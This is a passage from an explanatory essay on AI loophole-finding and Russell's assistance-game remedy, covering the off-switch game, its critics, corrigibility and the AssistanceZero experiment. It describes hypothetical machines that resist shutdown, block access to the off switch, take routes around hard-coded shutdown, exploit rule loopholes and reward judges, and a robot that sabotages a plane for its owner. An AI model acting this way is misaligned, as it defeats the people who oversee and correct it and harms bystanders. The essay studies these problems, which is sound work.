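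The models were worse at recognising schemes that didn't work. When the researchers changed one step so that a scheme was bound to fail, Claude Sonnet 4 still rated 20 of the 36 altered schemes as legally viable, and OpenAI's o3 rated 12.

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, studied what happens when the rules change in response to exploited loopholes. They built simulations of 32 real sets of rules, on subjects from airline tickets to international tax, and left out the amendments that had later closed known loopholes. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model, to score as highly as possible under the original rules, without asking it to find loopholes. Whenever one of the model's plans exploited a loophole, the system added a rule against it to the next prompt.

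On average, the model's plans matched 61.25 per cent of the missing amendments. Training accounts for only part of this result, because sampling many plans from the model before training matched 53.75 per cent. The loopholes were also public knowledge, so the model's training data may have included descriptions of them. On simulations with planted loopholes, training did no better than the best of the simpler search methods.

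In five simulations that Liu and colleagues extended to 100 rounds, the model kept adapting to new rules and finding loopholes. Its later plans often kept an old trick while complying with the wording of the new rule. The new rules did have some effect. Scores mostly peaked early, and in four of the five simulations no plan passed in the final round. Harsher penalties had less effect. Multiplying them by 20 delayed the first loophole but hardly changed how many the model eventually found. The simulations used a simplified world where another language model worked out the consequences of each plan, so the results are evidence about the mechanism, not about how much damage such a model would do to real institutions.

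All three groups of researchers want governments to use these tools first. A legislature could search a draft law for loopholes and close them before the law took effect. Blair-Stanek and colleagues have given their full set of schemes to IRS researchers and published only five. Liu and colleagues' simulation of American drug-patent law produced a list of new rules that would have been useful to regulators in 2002. The first rule matched a reform that Congress passed in 2003, the next ones resembled limits that the Supreme Court set in 2013, and later ones resembled bills that Congress has still not passed.

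This answers part of Russell's case, which assumes that "mere humans" do the drafting. Drafters would still need experts to discard the false alarms, and they could not simply adopt the repairs their tools proposed. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, such repairs often blocked the visible gain but left the underlying trick intact. In tax, drafters and avoiders would have roughly the same tools, so a thorough search before enactment might leave avoiders little to find. Drafters facing a machine more capable than any of their tools could not rely on such a search. To check for every loophole the machine could find, they would have to ask the machine itself and trust its answer.

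## Russell's remedy: a machine that wants to defer

Russell's remedy is to change what the machine maximises, rather than its rules, so that it scores worse by getting around people than by consulting them.

### The three principles

Russell sets out the design in *Human Compatible* as three principles (p. 173). The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible. The machine is at first uncertain what those preferences are. Human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. He wrote the principles as a guide for researchers, not as laws for machines to obey. He uses "preferences" to mean everything a person might care about, arbitrarily far into the future. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn that she wants coffee, without coming to want coffee itself.

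Russell calls a situation of this kind an assistance game. The person and the machine both try to satisfy the person's preferences, which only the person knows. In his first example, Harriet and her robot Robbie make paperclips and staples. One paperclip and one staple are together worth $1 to Harriet, and Robbie considers every split of that dollar between the two items equally likely. Harriet goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. Robbie then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

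Suppose a paperclip is worth 45¢ to Harriet and a staple 55¢. On her own, she would make two staples. But Robbie would respond to two staples by making 90 more, and 92 staples are worth $50.60 to her. If she makes one of each, he makes 50 of each, and the total is worth $51. So she makes one of each, as she would for any paperclip value between 44.6¢ and 55.4¢. This code comes from solving the game, and nobody programmed it into either player. Robbie learns enough from her choice to act in her interest, although he never learns the exact values.

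### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), which Russell co-wrote, applied this idea to switching a machine off. In the book's version, Robbie is considering an expensive hotel for Harriet. He doesn't know how much she would like it at that price, and thinks its net value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to +60.

If Robbie books at once, the expected value is the average, +10. If he switches himself off, it is 0. He can also explain the plan and wait. There is a 40 per cent chance that Harriet would dislike the hotel, in which case she switches him off. There is a 60 per cent chance that she would like it, in which case she lets him go ahead, and the average value in that range is +30. Waiting is therefore worth

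0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 30 = +18.

Waiting is worth 8 more than booking on average because Harriet would stop a bad booking. The booking has a 40 per cent chance of being bad, and if bad it would be worth −20 to her on average.

The general result has the same explanation. Let U be the value of the plan to the person, and suppose she switches the machine off exactly when U is negative. Waiting is then worth the expected value of max(U, 0), while the better of acting and switching off is worth max(E[U], 0). The first is never smaller than the second, and it is larger whenever the machine gives some probability to the plan being good for her and some to its being bad. Her decision provides information without reducing the plan's value, so on average waiting cannot make the outcome worse. Waiting helps only because her decision depends on U. A random power cut would provide no information about her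 preferences, so the machine would have no reason to leave itself exposed to one.

In this model, "acting at once" covers every way of keeping Harriet from the switch, including disabling it, digging a moat and locking the door. Robbie would lose the benefit of her decision in each case, so it prefers waiting to all of them, and no drafter has to think of them in advance.

The advantage of waiting disappears once the machine is sure whether the plan is good or bad. If Robbie thought the hotel was worth between +10 and +60, booking and waiting would both be worth 35. The advantage can also be very small while the machine is still unsure. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, considers a range from −10 to +90, where booking is worth 40 and waiting 40.5.

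### Costs and mistaken answers

One complication Russell discusses is that asking takes up Harriet's time. A machine that knows this will ask less often, and Russell thinks it should. In the first hotel example, Robbie would still ask unless the interruption made Harriet worse off by more than 8. In Neth's example, he would not ask if it made her worse off by more than 0.5.

Harriet can also make mistakes. Russell says a self-driving car shouldn't let a two-year-old passenger switch it off on a freeway, and that the more erratic a person is, the more uncertain a machine must be before it defers to her. If Harriet gives the wrong answer with probability ε, however much is at stake, waiting is worth 18 − 26ε in the first hotel example, so Robbie waits as long as she errs less than about 31 per cent of the time. In the second example, the limit is about 1.2 per cent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues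 made an assumption more favourable to waiting, that people err mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later solved the game for any belief and any pattern of human error.

Neth uses the second example to argue that the off-switch game guarantees much less than it seems to. If Harriet errs 2 per cent of the time, Robbie should book without asking. Even if he heard her answer first, he would still book after a "no". The chance that she really dislikes the hotel would then be about 84 per cent, but the possible gain is so much larger than the possible loss that booking is still worth about +2.8.

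Neth accepts that Robbie is right to ignore an answer that is probably not worth following, if Robbie began with reasonable beliefs. But designers made the machine uncertain about its objective because they couldn't specify the right one, and it is presumably just as hard to specify the right prior, the machine's initial probabilities for the person's preferences.

The example also depends heavily on Robbie's belief that little can go wrong. If he gave a 1 per cent chance to the booking being a disaster worth −1,000 to Harriet, and kept his old beliefs for the other 99 per cent, he would wait as long as she erred less than about 21 per cent of the time. A machine that allows for a small chance of disaster can therefore tolerate a lot of human error. Neth's point is that whether a machine allows for that chance depends on its prior.

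Neth also questions whether machines will always want free information. The theorem that free information is valuable assumes that a machine maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and a machine that is unsure of its own updating can sometimes do better by refusing to learn. Machines designed to give extra weight to the worst case may also avoid information because it might mislead them. These arguments show that deference isn't guaranteed, but they don't show that a well-designed assistant would often resist its owner. Neth replies that people send misleading signals all the time, and that a single failure could be irreversible.

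### When the machine knows something the person doesn't

Even a perfectly rational person may lack information the machine has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, another paper with Russell as a co-author, illustrate this with a person who wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Her assistant knows whether a piece of code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

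| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human does best by refusing on version 1.0 and agreeing on version 2.0, which gives an average of +1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is +1.75. So the best assistant sometimes acts without asking her, even though it shares her goals and she makes no mistakes.

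If the assistant can tell the person everything it knows, it can always defer to her without loss. But Garber and colleagues prove that a limited communication channel can make the assistant defer less, and so can giving the person more information. They also show that an assistant that knows everything the person knows never needs to defer to her, which matters if the machine is more capable than any human.

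In the file example, bypassing the person is better for her by her own standards, but she cannot easily tell this assistant from one that bypasses her because it has the wrong objective.

### A prior that leaves out the truth

A machine's uncertainty shrinks as it learns more. If its prior gave some probability to Harriet's real preferences, Russell expects it to become more accurate as it becomes more certain. It will eventually stop deferring, but by then she will never want to switch it off.

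Robbie can act against Harriet's interests if his prior excludes her real preferences. Suppose a paperclip is worth 12¢ to Harriet, but Robbie is certain that the value lies between 25¢ and 75¢. The more he watches her, the surer he becomes that it is 25¢, the closest value he considers possible. He would then give up one staple to make five paperclips, expecting Harriet to gain 50¢, when she would actually lose 28¢.

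Robbie now has a fixed and mistaken objective. If Harriet reaches for the switch, he will conclude that she is making an error, and he has a reason to stop her. The loophole principle therefore applies to him again. If a rule forbade him to disable the switch, he could still keep her from reaching it, for example by surrounding it with a moat.

Russell's answer is that the machine should never rule out a possible human preference in advance. He admits this is difficult. A machine managing the climate might consider temperature, rainfall and sea level but not the colour of the sky, and turn the sky orange for a small improvement in the rest. To avoid this, it would have to treat human behaviour it can't explain as a sign of a preference it hasn't considered. Russell knew of no working machine of this kind when he wrote the book.

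Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that a programming error can do the same damage. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an earlier name for assistance games.) In his example, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. A person knows which value is correct and can advise the machine. But there is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer got a sign wrong, in which case the machine values the −50 outcome at +54. The faulty machine takes the risky action whatever the person advises, and it ignores an order to shut down because every outcome it considers possible is better than stopping.

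Carey then hard-codes the machine to obey the shutdown order. This works until he adds a route that bypasses the point where the person can order a shutdown, and the faulty machine takes it. He also tries compensating the machine for whatever it expects to lose by shutting down. That works if the detour leaves the machine slightly worse off, but fails if the detour brings even a small gain. Carey concludes that designers should look for a shutdown mechanism that depends on one small, verified piece of code, because they are unlikely to get a whole prior right.

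### Fully updated deference

Yudkowsky's best-known objection is that uncertainty gives a machine a reason to learn from people rather than to obey them. According to Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, people might tell a machine that it should let them shut it down because they know more about its true goal than it does. But the machine may do better by observing them to learn what they know, and then pursuing the goal itself.

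*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, turns this into a dialogue. An AI plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour, which it guesses is blue. The humans argue that it should let them switch it off, since they know their favourite colour and it doesn't. It asks what the colour is, they answer red, and it kills them and makes red paperclips.

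The AI in the dialogue is uncertain about the colour but certain about the paperclips, so its prior excludes what people really want. To that extent, the objection illustrates a problem Russell had already described. He would reply that a machine with a wide enough prior would discover that people don't want paperclips at all. It would also have good reason to keep learning for a long time before doing anything irreversible, because a mistake would do so much harm.

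But people want an off switch mainly in case they have made a mistake in the design. The post distinguishes a "sovereign" AI, which is so good that nobody needs to stop it, from a "corrigible" one, which people can stop and correct if it goes wrong. Russell's machine begins as something like a corrigible AI and is supposed to become a sovereign one. If its prior is wrong, it stops accepting correction without having become good. The same can happen with a wide prior if the machine misunderstands how people's behaviour reflects their preferences, since more observation may only strengthen the wrong conclusion.

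Russell's supporters and critics disagree largely about how much designers have to get right. His supporters think the machine's prior over human preferences only needs to be broad, which is easier than writing down those preferences exactly. His critics think even a broad prior is too much to rely on when the machine could resist any later repair. The critics have the stronger case as long as nobody knows how to build such a prior.

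### The loyal assistant

A machine can defer perfectly to its owner and still treat everyone else badly. In an example from *Human Compatible* (pp. 215–217), Harriet has forgotten her twentieth-anniversary dinner and arranged to meet the secretary-general that evening. Her robot, Robbie, solves the problem by causing a computer fault that delays the secretary-general's plane.

If Harriet cares about other people, Robbie won't delay planes or steal from online bank accounts, because she wouldn't want him to. If she is indifferent to them, he has no reason to avoid doing so. Society must then restrain him with rules, which he has an incentive to get around.

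Some people have proposed strict liability, which would make Harriet or the manufacturer pay for any harm Robbie caused, even if they were not at fault. Most American states apply this rule to the owners of dogs that bite. Strict liability would give Robbie a reason to keep Harriet out of trouble, but Russell replies that Robbie could do so by hiding what he had done. This reply goes a little too far, since liability would still deter harms that are hard to hide. But the deterrent would weaken as machines became more capable, because they could hide more harms.

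Robbie could also do plenty of harm legally. He would push into supermarket queues and walk past a stranger having a heart attack to keep Harriet's ice cream from melting. Russell imagines legislatures passing hundreds of new laws a day to deal with such behaviour.

He concludes that a machine must weigh other people's preferences as well as its owner's. He suggests counting everyone equally as a starting point, but acknowledges that philosophers and economists have argued about such trade-offs for centuries. This change also complicates deference. If Harriet ordered Robbie to delay the plane, he ought to refuse, so she could no longer overrule him on everything. The off-switch game has only one person who can press the switch, so it doesn't cover cases where two people disagree about whether to press it.

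### Working assistance games

For years, researchers solved assistance games only in tiny artificial worlds, usually with about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Russell, built an assistant for a version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks (*AssistanceZero*, 2025). Only the player sees the plan of the house, which is one of more than 10^400 possible plans. The player and the assistant share a score that rises with each correct change to the building and falls with each wrong one.

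A standard reinforcement learning method produced an assistant that did almost nothing, probably because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost it points. AssistanceZero separates guessing from acting. A neural network predicts the plan and the player's next move, and a search program uses these predictions to choose what to do.

With a simulated player, the assistant built about 26 per cent of the house and reduced the player's actions from 245 to 179. Real players rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human expert and 4.0 for the expert. It also learned from corrections, often removing the other wrong blocks after a player removed one or two.

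The experiment shows that an assistance game can work with a huge number of goals, but it did not test whether the assistant would let anyone switch it off. It also did not test what happens when a person wants something the assistant cannot represent, because the assistant could represent any house that fitted in the grid. Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding one of the simpler assistants only for its own correct blocks. This small change brought back an incentive to interfere, and they warned that it could be dangerous because the assistant might gain by stopping the player from building.

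Work in 2026 has been mostly mathematical. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives learning methods with proven guarantees for a restricted class of assistance games, because finding the best joint strategy is intractable in general. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) addresses a limit on learning by observation. If the same action is best for two different goals, a machine that assumes the person is acting as she would alone can't be certain which goal she has, however rational she is. In the proposed method, the person chooses actions to teach the machine her goal and the machine interprets them that way, much as Harriet and Robbie do with paperclips. The method finds the best strategy when a single step can settle the uncertainty, but planning over many steps remains intractable.

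Nobody has yet shown that this approach makes a leading language model defer. Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how developers might try. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would talk to that user, and another model that knew the task would judge the result. The assistant would then have a reason to ask questions and less reason to fool the user. But developers don't write a language model's prior by hand, and training might teach the assistant to ask questions without giving it the uncertainty that Russell relies on. The assistant could also exploit the judge's score, as models already exploit faulty programming tests.
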